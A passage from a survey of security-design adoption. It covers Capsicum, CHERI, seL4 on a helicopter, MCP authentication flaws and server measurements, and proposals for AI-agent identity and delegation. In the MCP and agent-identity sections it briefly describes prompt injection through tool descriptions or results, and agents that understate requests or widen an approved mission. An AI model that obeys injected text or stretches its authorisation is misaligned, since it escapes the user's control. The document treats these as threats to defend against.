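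The lack of applications explains more. A new operating system starts with almost no software. KeyKOS could run Unix programs by emulating Unix, but the programs kept their ambient authority within the emulation. Developers had to rewrite a program to give its parts separate permissions, and they had little reason to do so for a system with few users. An operating system therefore has a network effect after all, because its value to each user depends on how much software its other users attract. Drivers present a similar problem, since manufacturers write them for the systems their customers already have.

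Buyers also can't easily tell a secure system from one whose maker only says it is secure, and a computer with capabilities appears to work no better than one without them until someone attacks it. This would have made it difficult to charge enough to pay for the missing software.

Related designs spread where these two obstacles were absent. IBM's System/38, announced in 1978, used capabilities to control access to memory, and businesses bought thousands of them for the built-in database. Qualcomm put an L4 microkernel, from the same family as seL4, into the modems of more than a billion phones. Users do not install applications on a modem, and manufacturers chose the kernel for practical reasons such as cost. In both cases, buyers did not need to value capabilities or know about them.

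### Capsicum: capabilities inside Unix

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, so that developers could keep their existing software and adopt capabilities one program at a time.

Unix already had file descriptors, which are similar to capabilities. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a number it then uses in place of the file's name. A program can't forge a descriptor but can pass one to another program. However, descriptors grant more access than necessary. A program with a read-only descriptor could still change the file's permissions. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that permits only operations selected from a set of about 60.

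It also adds a "capability mode", which a program enters with a single instruction to the operating system and can never leave. In this mode the program can't open files by name, contact new network addresses or interfere with other programs. It can use only the capabilities it already has and any that other programs pass to it.

Watson and colleagues adapted tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, to run in capability mode by adding only about ten lines of code. The tool's packet-decoding code had a history of security flaws, which an attacker could exploit by sending it a malicious packet. The program opens its network connection at the start, and afterwards only reads and prints packets. Two of the new lines, placed between these stages, turn on capability mode, and the rest stop the program from reading the keyboard. A similar two-line change protected dhclient, which obtains a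 network address for the computer. The compression tool gzip needed 409 lines, about 16% of its size, because they had to move the risky code into a separate process.

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, needed about 100 lines out of 4.3 million. Google had already split it into processes, each with its own task, and had written different code to restrict them on each operating system:

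| System | Method of restricting Chromium | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access control lists | 22,350 |
| Linux | seccomp, which filters requests to the kernel | 11,301 |
| Linux | chroot, which limits a process to one directory | 605 |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt, a separate policy file | 560 |
| Linux | SELinux, a system-wide policy | 200 |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 |

The line counts measure effort, not strength, and the comparison slightly favors Capsicum because it could reuse code from the Mac version. But the shorter alternatives were also weaker. For instance, the SELinux policy let the restricted processes read every file in the system's settings directory.

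Hardy would have expected trouble from this approach, because he thought capabilities had to be the foundation. He wrote that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms had suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. Watson and colleagues did run into such problems. After the change, tcpdump could no longer look up domain names, because a standard library tried to open a settings file after the program had entered capability mode. The restricted part of dhclient could still write anything to the system log. They found such faults with testing tools and could fix them, but a developer who only adds two lines may overlook them.

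Capsicum benefits even a lone adopter. Once FreeBSD included it, any developer could use it to protect a program immediately, whatever other developers did. FreeBSD has enabled it by default since 2014. Its reach is limited mainly because few computers run FreeBSD. Google engineers adapted Capsicum for Linux, but the Linux maintainers did not accept their version. The maintainers have since added some similar functions, such as a way to open files only within a given directory.

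### CHERI: capabilities in the processor

Capsicum can limit the damage from a memory error in tcpdump but does not prevent the error. CHERI, which SRI International and the University of Cambridge began in 2010, prevents such errors by building capabilities into the processor. Neumann and Watson (2010) planned from the start for CHERI to run existing software alongside new code, and for each layer of a system to use as much of the protection as suited it.

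Programs written in C or C++ find their data through pointers, which on most processors are just numbers giving a location in memory. If a program has set aside 16 bytes for a name and someone enters 20, the last four can overwrite whatever comes next, and attackers often use such errors to take over a program. A CHERI pointer also records which memory it can reach and what the program may do there, so the processor blocks the write at the seventeenth byte.

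The processor also keeps a hidden one-bit tag for each pointer to mark it as genuine. If a program overwrites any part of the pointer as ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and will not use the pointer again. A program can narrow a pointer's limits before passing it on, but can't widen them. On 64-bit processors these pointers take up 128 bits, so programs need somewhat more memory.

Most existing code needs few changes to run on CHERI. In 2021 Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson reported that one engineer had adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three months by changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). They estimated that CHERI would have stopped or limited nearly three-quarters of that software's past vulnerabilities. Part of this benefit requires developers to divide their programs into compartments, which takes more work than recompiling them.

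Another reason CHERI is harder to adopt than Capsicum is that it requires a new processor. Chip makers have little reason to produce one until there is software for it, and software companies have little reason to adapt their programs until they can buy the chip. The British government tried to break this deadlock in 2019 with £70 million for a programme called Digital Security by Design. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, built Morello, a prototype not meant for sale. Companies and universities received test boards from 2022. Programs ran more slowly on Morello, but researchers estimated that a mature design would be only about 2–3% slower on a standard set of tests.

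The first commercial chips are much smaller and use CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the simple processors inside appliances and industrial equipment. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first CHERIoT chip in March 2026. A founder of SCI Semiconductor, the British company that makes the chip, wrote the announcement. According to CHERI Alliance's *lowRISC and SCI Semiconductor Release Sunburst Chip Repository for Secure Microcontroller Development* (2025), these chips were expected during 2025. In November 2025, CHERIoT (2025) gave 2026 as the target for mass production and said that the organisation behind RISC-V, an open processor design, was working on a CHERI standard.

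Microcontrollers are a sensible place to start because one manufacturer often chooses both the chip and all the software on a device. But SCI was still a small company when Design & Reuse wrote about it, with 20 staff and just over £1 million in government grants. Its chief executive said in the article that memory-safe chips had been shown to prevent 70% of all attacks. The figure resembles Microsoft's finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Microsoft was counting vulnerabilities rather than attacks, many of which rely on stolen passwords or deceived users.

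### Fuchsia and WASI

Google took the clean-slate route with Fuchsia, whose programs can reach resources only through capabilities. In 2021 it began installing Fuchsia on Nest Hub smart displays already in people's homes. Most owners probably noticed nothing, because Google controlled the device and its software and had written the display's interface with tools that worked on both the old and new systems. Phones would be much harder to switch, because their owners expect millions of existing Android apps to work.

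WASI brings capabilities to programs in WebAssembly, a portable format first designed for web browsers. It defines how these programs use files and networks outside the browser. A program starts with no access, and whoever runs it passes in capabilities for particular directories. Passing in the whole disk removes this protection. WASI's first version drew on CloudABI, which came from Capsicum. Developers mostly choose WebAssembly because the same program runs on many kinds of machine, and they get the capabilities with it.

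### Retrofitting a helicopter

The best evidence that a capability system can improve a large existing product comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The product was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into its original software and could have crashed it or flown it anywhere they chose.

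The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for tasks such as communicating with the ground and using the camera. The mission computer ran one large program on Linux. Klein and colleagues describe how Boeing's engineers moved it to seL4 in stages:

1. They put the whole Linux system, unchanged, inside a virtual machine on seL4. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a separate computer. This stage did not improve security but made the later ones possible.
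2. They divided the program between two virtual machines, one for the ground link and one for the camera, and moved the shared network connection into a separate component. They allowed only the communication between these parts that the helicopter needed.
3. They rewrote the ground link, the encryption and the mission manager as small programs that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux.
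4. They analysed how secure the whole system was, given how far they could trust each part.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the researchers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

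Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, calls this method a "cyber-retrofit" in *Formal Methods at Scale*, by analogy with reinforcing old buildings against earthquakes. It avoided the application problem because Boeing could keep its existing software and rewrite only the most important parts. A company that wanted an immediate return would find the first stage hard to justify, since it took effort and gave no protection. But the organisation that did this work would also benefit from the later stages, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to go first.

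The method suited the helicopter because a small component could check every command before it reached the flight computer. Klein and colleagues expect less benefit where security depends on the behaviour of many large components, or where the connections between components change while the system is running. The camera's virtual machine could still send false data, so the mission manager had to check what it received. Proofs covered the kernel and parts of the code connecting the components, but the team's argument that the whole helicopter was secure remained informal. DARPA (2025) reports that the programme's tools have since passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies.

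### Growing a secure system inside the old one

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) proposes something similar for computing in general. It argues that engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but that nobody can afford to rebuild trillions of dollars' worth of software from scratch. Its alternative is a "genetic takeover", a term from Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with one kind of genetic material and later switched to another. The new system grows within the existing one without competing with it directly. It has to work with the old system and be viable while the old system still dominates. Once enough people use the new system, they can gradually stop relying on the old one.

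Peterson and colleagues give the personal computer as a precedent. Companies had so much mainframe software that mainframes seemed impossible to displace. PCs did other jobs at first, and took over much of the mainframe's work only after they had their own software and users. This strategy needs a new system that offers something the old one cannot. People bought PCs because they were cheap and fit on a desk. A secure system that does the same things as the old one has no such attraction, as Dovrolis argued about clean-slate internet designs.

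In 2017 they listed Capsicum, CHERI and running Linux on seL4 among the promising attempts, but acknowledged that none had been widely adopted. These projects have since shown that capabilities can coexist with older software, but they have not yet made much of that software obsolete. On the helicopter, Linux still ran the camera, and anyone who broke into that part could still do anything within it.

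Peterson and colleagues doubt that a disastrous attack would speed up the change, because people in an emergency tend to spend more on the methods they already regard as best practice and avoid anything that seems experimental. They therefore want the replacement to begin before a crisis, and consider the software that runs the US electricity grid the most urgent place to start.

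## Model Context Protocol: security added after adoption

Most of the designs described so far had to compete with systems that people had used for years. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format AI agents use to call external tools, faced much less competition when Anthropic released it in November 2024. Its designers could have required servers to check who was calling them, but left this out of the first version. Developers adopted MCP quickly, and its maintainers have been adding security since.

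### One tool call

Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connection for each pair of AI application and service. Ten applications and 100 services could need 1,000 connections. MCP provides a common format that each application and service implements once, which reduces the total to 110 implementations.

An MCP connection has three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection. The server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's computer, where the host starts it, or on the web.

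Suppose the travel company's agent needs a flight from Zurich to Oslo. In the versions before July 2026, the call went like this:

1. The client sent an opening message with its protocol version, and the server replied with its own version and features.
2. The client requested a list of tools. For each tool, the server returned a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as two airports and a date.
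3. The host gave these descriptions to the model along with the user's request, and the model wrote a call to the flight-search tool.
4. The client sent the call to the server, which ran the search and returned the results.
5. The host added the results to the text the model was reading, and the model carried on with its task.

MCP standardises the messages between client and server. It can't ensure that the contents of those messages are safe for the model to read, so an attacker can attempt prompt injection through a tool's description or its results. A server on the web also has to decide whose calls to accept.

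A developer who wrote an MCP server could use it immediately with any application that supported the protocol, so early adopters didn't have to wait for anyone else. OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, which made each existing server more useful.

### Adding OAuth in stages

Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers built it for one AI application and a server on the same computer. The operating system already controlled who could start such a server, so a login would have added little. But when a server is on the web, anyone who finds its address can send it a call.

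The March 2025 revision of MCP added OAuth as an option for servers on the web. OAuth usually requires an application's developer to register it with each service in advance and supply a return address. After a user approves access, the service sends a one-time code to that address, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. Registering by hand is impractical when any client may connect to any of thousands of servers, so the revision recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client registers itself.

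This is convenient, but it is risky if a server accepts any return address from anyone. An attacker can then register their own address and trick a user into approving the request, which sends the authorization code to the attacker.

In November 2025 the maintainers made a safer method their first choice. The client's publisher posts a document on its website listing the permitted return addresses, and the login service fetches it. An attacker can't change the list without taking over the website. But the maintainers kept dynamic registration as a fallback so existing software would still work, and a server that accepts careless registrations remains vulnerable even if it also supports the new method.

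The revision of 28 July 2026 formally deprecated dynamic registration. InfoQ (2026) reports that removal is due after summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the replacement arrived. The revision also requires clients to check which login service issued a response, so that an attacker can't pass off one service's response as another's. Login services may still leave out the information clients need for this check, but the project's blog, Model Context Protocol, says that a future version will expect clients to reject responses without it.

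### Two studies of live servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live MCP servers among 28,715 candidates found through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of the live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key.

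Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including Shodan, software registries and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers in July 2026. Of the 414 he audited, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

That figure counts all servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with a fixed token or key. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Padilla excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, as servers with OAuth often do. He counted servers that offered tools without any credential in only one scan, where he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. The two studies therefore don't show that security got worse between May and August.

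| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of candidates | 2 search engines | 11 sources |
| Confirmed live servers | 7,973 | 640 |
| Servers behind the main figure | 7,973 | 414 |
| Without OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% |
| No authentication at all | 40.55% | 23% of 464 in one scan |

Both studies count every server equally, whether it is a weekend experiment or belongs to a bank. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan were gone three days later. As with HTTPS, weighting the count by use might give quite different results.

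Zhou and colleagues also tested servers' OAuth implementations. Of 119 servers, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration, and 114 of those accepted any return address. 81 servers let a client omit or weaken the one-time secret that stops a thief from using a stolen authorization code, which makes a downgrade attack possible.

The 119 servers were not a random sample of the 2,428 with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues kept only those that supported dynamic registration and that an outsider could test from start to finish, which excluded 316 servers behind strict company access controls. The rate among all servers with OAuth may be considerably lower. Still, nearly every developer in the sample who used the recommended method got it wrong. Zhou and colleagues think that many built only enough of OAuth to make a connection work, after the specification went from no required authentication to a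 full framework in about a year.

### The security-deficit argument

Bucknall and colleagues argue that problems like these will become harder to fix as MCP spreads. A new method has to work alongside the old one without interrupting service, and a server's owner has to pay for an improvement that may bring little benefit until clients also change. They call the accumulated result a security deficit and cite the survival of dynamic registration as an early sign of how it could develop.

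They also state that they have not measured such a deficit in MCP. They argue only that the conditions for one are present, and they call for empirical studies. The two server studies only partly meet that need, since each describes security at about one time. Testing the argument would require repeating such measurements to see whether insecure servers become rarer or harder to fix as MCP grows.

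In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that when MCP's official software starts a server on the user's own computer, it passes the startup command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the host's settings could therefore run their own program. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". It considers the settings trusted, so it holds the application's developer responsible for protecting them.

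One proposed fix was for hosts to start only servers with a published, verified description, called a manifest. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published one. Client makers would also have had to enforce the rule.

Anthropic's position is reasonable when users type the command themselves, but weaker when they copy settings from websites or install servers through other software, because they can't be expected to inspect each command. Hosts might have been able to phase in the fix by first warning about servers that lacked a manifest, then blocking them only once most servers had one. The maintainers could have required manifests with little disruption in November 2024, when hardly any servers existed.

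### The case for starting simple

A stricter protocol might never have had enough users for its security to matter, which would fit Thaler and Aboba's findings on how protocols get started. Compulsory manifests and OAuth would have put off developers who only wanted to connect a chat program to files on their own laptop. The maintainers also recommended dynamic registration before they learned from use how badly developers would implement it, and a stricter first version could have made that mistake compulsory.

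The July 2026 revision supports this view, because it fundamentally changed a protocol that was already popular. Previously, the opening message could create a session, and the client's later requests then had to reach a machine that could access that session. A company running a server on ten machines had to direct each client to the right one or give all ten a shared store of sessions. The revision removed both the opening message and the session. Each request now includes everything the server needs, so any machine can handle it. According to Model Context Protocol, this change "needed a clean break", but breaking changes should not become the norm.

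Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, says that the move to the new version is "not a breaking change", although the old and new message formats are incompatible. The official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that many developers use to build clients and servers, can handle both formats. A server built with the new SDK can also serve most old clients, like a dual-stack machine. Servers that still need the old sessions have to run two handlers side by side.

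A new policy also keeps deprecated features working for at least twelve months. Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* warns that the policy covers only features on the deprecated list and does not guarantee that old clients can reach new servers. Tiwari (2026) wrote in November, in *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, that the main problem since the release had been servers that rejected old clients because they supported only the new version.

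The revision is weaker evidence that MCP can still make breaking changes for security. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the removal of sessions as one of the changes developers had requested most, because it made large servers easier to run. The people who had to do the work therefore benefited from it. Removing dynamic registration, by contrast, would mainly protect users, and the maintainers chose to deprecate it over a long period instead of removing it immediately.

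### How fast servers moved

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, called the response to the revision "unusually fast" in *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, since cloud companies and toolmakers announced support within days. Its account covers suppliers, however, and many individual servers took longer to support the revision.

In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent an old-style and a new-style opening request to each of 1,000 web servers chosen at random from MCP's official registry, first on 24 October and again on 24 November. Among the servers whose version they could identify without logging in, 79.7% (499 of 626) supported only the old protocol in October and 72.9% (400 of 549) in November. Part of this drop occurred because one hosting address, which hosted 46 of the old servers, stopped responding.

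Tracking the same servers from month to month gives a better measure of migration. Of 422 that supported only the old protocol in October and were still identifiable in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one, and none had dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain, and without that domain the rate was 2.7%. If those monthly rates continued, half of the old servers would have added the new protocol after roughly 10 to 25 months. This is only a rough guide, because two measurements can't establish a steady rate.

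The old protocol was also still spreading. Wang and colleagues report that 581 of the sampled servers first appeared in the registry after an earlier study in late August, so at most 419 were there before it. Since 499 of the sampled servers supported only the old protocol in October, at least 80 of those must have joined the registry after the earlier study, a month or more after the revision came out.

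The sample may understate migration among important servers. About 29% revealed nothing without a login, and these probably include many commercial services. Wang and colleagues gave every entry equal weight, whereas a few large operators led the move to TLS 1.3 and QUIC. They also didn't test how servers register clients, so their results don't show how quickly the security improvements are spreading.

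### Scanning, warnings and procurement

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up those improvements, modelled on the measures they credit with spreading HTTPS. Someone could offer free, automated scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official SDKs could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for the critical servers they use.

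Scanning is useful, but it won't have the effect that Let's Encrypt had. A free certificate gave website owners what they lacked, but developers still have to fix the problems that a free scan finds. Padilla has already released his scanner for free, and he found that some developers fixed problems within a day while others didn't respond for weeks. Scanners also raise false alerts. Zhou and colleagues checked their tool's 379 alerts by hand and found that about one in seven were false.

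A scanner that reads only the official registry cannot find malicious tool descriptions, because the registry's format has no place for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports finding none in 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers. The scanner would have to contact each server or inspect its code, and do so again after every update. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions before its author added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address.

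If a host warned about every server without authentication today, the warning would appear for about two in five of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Chrome's HTTPS-first default was delayed for a similar reason. Some MCP servers, such as one that only provides weather forecasts, don't need a login. A host could limit its warnings to unauthenticated servers that handle private data or run commands. When an agent works unattended, nobody sees a warning, so the host would have to block the connection.

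Changing the defaults for people who build servers looks more promising. Padilla says the easiest way to create an MCP web server currently produces one without authentication. He recommends that the SDKs turn OAuth on unless the developer deliberately switches it off. The SDKs get nearly half a billion downloads a month, so a new default would reach many new servers quickly. It would also spare developers much of the work that Zhou and colleagues found them doing badly, provided the SDKs' own implementation was sound. Existing servers would not change until their owners updated them.

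Procurement rules would work best on companies that sell MCP services to large organisations. The American OSI rule was weak because it covered purchases but not use. A company can avoid this weakness by blocking uncertified servers on its own systems, and an MCP extension already lets IT staff decide centrally which servers employees may use. But a purchasing rule would not have protected the 5,000 customer records that Zhou and colleagues found, because the company had mistakenly put its own internal server online without a login. Scanning its own network could have revealed the mistake.

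Bucknall and colleagues add that these measures can spread only protections that the specification already defines. Many attacks also exploit weaknesses in the models, which authentication does not fix. A hotel-booking server that implements OAuth correctly could still return a page containing a prompt injection.

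## Agent identity: a new protocol or existing standards combined

Suppose an employee named Nina asks her company's AI agent to book a trip to Oslo. The agent has to deal with an airline, a hotel group and the company's card provider, and each needs to know who the agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. If the airline knows only that the agent works for Nina's employer, it can't tell whose booking to change. The card provider can't tell whether Nina may spend the company's money just from knowing that the agent acts for her.

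Engineers disagree about whether existing standards can supply these answers. Dick Hardt's AAuth is a new protocol. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's proposal, also called AAuth, extends OAuth. A third proposal, from a group at the IETF, would combine standards that companies already use.

### Where ordinary OAuth strains

Ordinary OAuth would handle the airline booking much as it handles access to an MCP server. When the developer registers the agent, the airline issues the agent a client ID. Nina then logs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, which might include "manage bookings". The agent then gets its access token.

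The client ID identifies the software, the login identifies Nina and the scope sets out what the agent may do. This works well for one familiar application and one airline.

However, the airline's client ID means nothing to the hotel group, so the developer has to register there too. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) points out that agents find services while they are working, too late for a developer to register with them. Newer registration methods, such as the one MCP now prefers, remove some of this work.

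Scopes are often too broad. A scope such as "manage bookings" would also let the agent cancel Nina's other trips. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express a narrower permission, such as one return flight to Oslo for at most 400 francs. The airline would have to define and enforce that kind of permission, so an agent's developer can't fix the problem alone.

Delegation can also hide which agent is making a request. If Nina's agent hands the hotel search to another company's agent and passes on its token, the hotel can't tell the two apart. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. OAuth already has an optional defence, DPoP, which ties a token to a key that the sender must prove it holds. A server can also exchange the token for a narrower one that names the second agent, provided the hotel trusts that server.

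Finally, the agent may need approval during its task. Suppose the cheap fare sells out while Nina is at dinner, and the next one costs 150 francs more than she allowed. OAuth's usual procedure starts with a person at a browser. Another standard, CIBA, can send an approval request to her phone, but the application has to start the process, even though the service is often the one that detects the need for further approval.

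### A signing key for every agent

Hardt edited the main OAuth 2.0 standard, published in 2012, and now works at the login company Hellō. In his new protocol, each running agent creates its own pair of keys. An agent provider, which in Nina's case could be a server at her company, checks the agent and gives it a token that binds the agent's public key to a name such as aauth:travel@company.example. The agent signs every request with its private key. The airline gets the provider's public key from a standard address on the provider's website, uses it to check the token, and checks the request with the agent's public key. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key. The agent doesn't have to register beforehand, because its first request serves as registration.

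A person server represents Nina and identifies her to services as the person the agent acts for. She or her employer chooses who runs it. The server issues a separate one-hour token for each service, with a different identifier for Nina in each, so the airline and the hotel can't use the identifiers to match their records about her.

These tokens identify Nina but don't grant permission. When the agent asks the airline to change a booking, the airline can return a signed description of the access required. The agent takes this to the person server, which asks Nina and issues a token for that access. If the card provider prefers to make its own decisions, it can run an access server. Nina's person server then has to request access from that server, which checks the card provider's rules before granting it.

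Nina's employer can also require a "mission", a record of an approved purpose. The agent might propose "book a return flight to Oslo for 12 to 14 January and a hotel near the conference centre, for under 900 francs in total", along with a list of tools. Once Nina approves, the person server stores the text and identifies it by its fingerprint. The server then logs the agent's later requests and checks each against the purpose and the earlier entries. If the agent requests access to Nina's medical records, the server can refuse or ask Nina, who can question the agent before deciding.

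How well this works depends on who or what judges whether a request fits the mission. Many cases are less clear than medical records, and the agent writes the justification that Nina reads. Hardt acknowledges that an agent could understate what it wants, so he requires the person server to show which words come from the agent and which from the service, and not to rely on the agent's words alone when it also has the service's description. An agent could also propose a modest mission and gradually widen it into one Nina would have refused at the start. Hardt recommends showing her all the accepted changes together, which helps if she reads them.

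The person server is also an attractive target, because anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate its users at every service that accepts it. Nina can move to a different person server, but that would not undo the damage.

### AAuth's path from API keys

AAuth is a new design, but Hardt planned for gradual adoption. Many programs now identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that a service issues and a developer copies into the program. A service could start by accepting agents' signatures as an alternative to its API keys. To connect an agent to a customer's account, it would send the customer a link to its existing login page, and then recognise the agent by the agent's signed token. The service could later add person servers, and then an access server. Agents can start using signatures before services support them, because services that don't recognise the signatures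 ignore them and continue with their old login method.

Hardt writes that an agent gains immediate value from each step. This is doubtful for the first step, because in the adoption threshold model signing has almost no benefit until a service checks the signatures. But AAuth becomes useful once one agent provider and one service adopt it, so it needs far less coordination than DNSSEC did. A company that runs both could replace its internal API keys without needing anyone else to adopt the protocol.

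Missions may be a better reason to adopt AAuth before others do. An employer that sets up a person server can record what its agents do and have them ask permission before using tools, even if no outside service has adopted AAuth. But the protocol doesn't force agents to ask. An agent taken over by a prompt injection might not, so the software around it would have to block unapproved tools.

During partial deployment, an airline that still accepts API keys remains exposed to anyone who steals one. The airline can stop accepting keys one customer at a time instead of switching every customer on the same day.

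AAuth is still Hardt's individual proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it. He published version 11 on 25 September 2026. Like all Internet-Drafts, it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

### Combining what companies already have

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, who works at AWS but was giving his own views, says that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. By his account, engineers at an IETF meeting in Montreal kept proposing new token formats and definitions of a program's identity, although companies already had working ones. He and Pieter Kasselman began drafting the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework that treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and describes how existing standards fit together.

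On Nina's trip, the agent would get its identity from SPIFFE, a standard that companies already use to identify programs on their own systems. SPIFFE gives each program a name, such as spiffe://company.example/travel-agent, and a credential that proves the name belongs to that program. Before issuing the credential, the company's server checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is running on. Nobody has to copy a secret into the program, and the credential soon expires. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is developing related standards for programs that work across several systems.

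The agent would then use OAuth to get permission. Nina has already logged in to her employer's identity provider, the server that handles staff logins. The identity provider signs a statement for the airline about Nina and the agent's request, and the airline's login server accepts it and issues its own access token. The hotel group and the card provider can do the same, so Nina doesn't have to log in at each of them. If the employer later discovers that someone has taken over the agent, it can warn all three companies through another existing standard, the Shared Signals Framework.

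AIMS requires less new software than AAuth, but each service must already trust the employer's identity provider. An airline with a corporate account for Nina's company may well trust it, but a family-run hotel that the agent just found almost certainly doesn't. Under AAuth, any person server can vouch for a user to any service without an earlier arrangement.

This advantage is limited because the hotel still has to decide how far to trust an unknown server. Hardt says that a person token proves only that the same entity has returned, not that anyone has checked its legal identity. That might be enough to hold a room for a guest who pays in advance, but the card provider would need to know much more before letting the agent charge the company. For the card, both designs rely on an existing relationship. AAuth is most useful with unfamiliar services when little is at stake.

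Lombardo also identifies gaps in the existing standards, including approval in the middle of a task and transaction tokens between organisations. Transaction tokens tell each program in a chain who requested an operation and why. He lists four follow-on drafts for gaps like these. In one of them, the airline would respond to a request for the more expensive fare with a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to an application that Nina uses, an authorisation server would get her approval, and the agent would receive a token for that one purchase.

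These drafts weaken Lombardo's slogan, because the lack of a way to approve a purchase is a gap in the standards. But they support his more practical point that small extensions to OAuth can fill such gaps without a new protocol. Someone still has to finish the extensions, and services have to adopt them. Under either design, an airline would have to write new software to handle Nina's dinner-time approval.

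His best evidence from practice is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data company, now let customers' programs log in with short-lived credentials from the customers' own systems instead of static API keys. This shows that one company can recognise another company's program using existing standards. The credentials identify the program, but they don't establish whether Nina has authorised it to buy a ticket.

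AIMS has advanced further at the IETF than AAuth. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) last appeared as an individual draft in July, and by 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it. The four original authors worked for AWS, Defakto Security, Ping Identity and Zscaler, which all sell security or identity products. They know the existing standards well, but their employers would benefit if customers kept using those standards. Hardt's employer would likewise benefit from demand for person servers.

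### Extending OAuth to phone calls

Rosenberg and White's AAuth, proposed in 2025, deals with the narrower problem of agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the agent can't send the user to a login page. At the time, Rosenberg worked at Five9, which makes call-centre software, and White at Bitwave, which makes accounting software.

Suppose Nina calls the airline's automated agent from a taxi. It might ask for her name, date of birth and booking reference, then send them to the airline's authorisation server, which would issue a token with limited permissions. A language model can mishear a detail or make one up, and the altered details might match another passenger. One of the proposal's main aims is to prevent such accidental impersonation.

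This extension would suit an airline that already uses OAuth, because the airline could add it to its own phone line and benefit immediately. It would help less with the rest of Nina's trip, because her company's agent would still need a way to identify itself to the hotel group and the card provider. Personal details are also weak proof of identity, since so many have leaked. The two proposals called AAuth therefore hardly compete with each other.

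### The case for new registries

Project NANDA, led by Ramesh Raskar of MIT, argues for changes to the infrastructure underneath all of these designs. Raskar and colleagues expect trillions of agents, and propose an index that updates in under a second to keep up with them. The index would hold each agent's cryptographic identifier and a verifiable description of what the agent can do, so a program could search by function, such as English-to-Spanish translation, instead of by name.

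They argue that a change in the domain name system can take up to about 24 hours to reach everyone, because some internet providers keep old records for too long. This delay could be a serious problem for an agent that had its own domain name and moved every few seconds. But Nina's agent sends requests to the airline, which replies over the same connection without looking up the agent's address. The airline only has to find the agent provider's public key, which can stay at the same web address for years.

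Other programs sometimes need to contact an agent first. The agent's host could give it a permanent web address and forward messages to wherever the agent is running. Raskar and colleagues object that this creates bottlenecks and single points of failure. The objection is fair, but an index that trillions of agents had to consult would face the same problems.

They also point out that cloud companies already run trillions of short-lived functions every month, which they offer as a sign of the coming load. But those functions run on today's internet without a public domain name and certificate for each one, which counts against their conclusion. Agents could mostly do the same unless strangers need to identify them independently.

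Their argument about revocation is stronger. Browsers have never had a fast, reliable way to learn that an authority has cancelled a certificate. Short-lived credentials reduce the problem without solving it. If a token lasts an hour and a thief takes over the agent at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make 18,000 in that time. AAuth and AIMS have ways to notify services sooner, but these work only if the services act on the notice.

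A card provider can check its own records for each payment and refuse it immediately. A fast index would let other services do something similar, but they would have to consult it before each request or subscribe to its updates. The added delay and dependence on another server may be worthwhile for a bank transfer, but not for a weather forecast.

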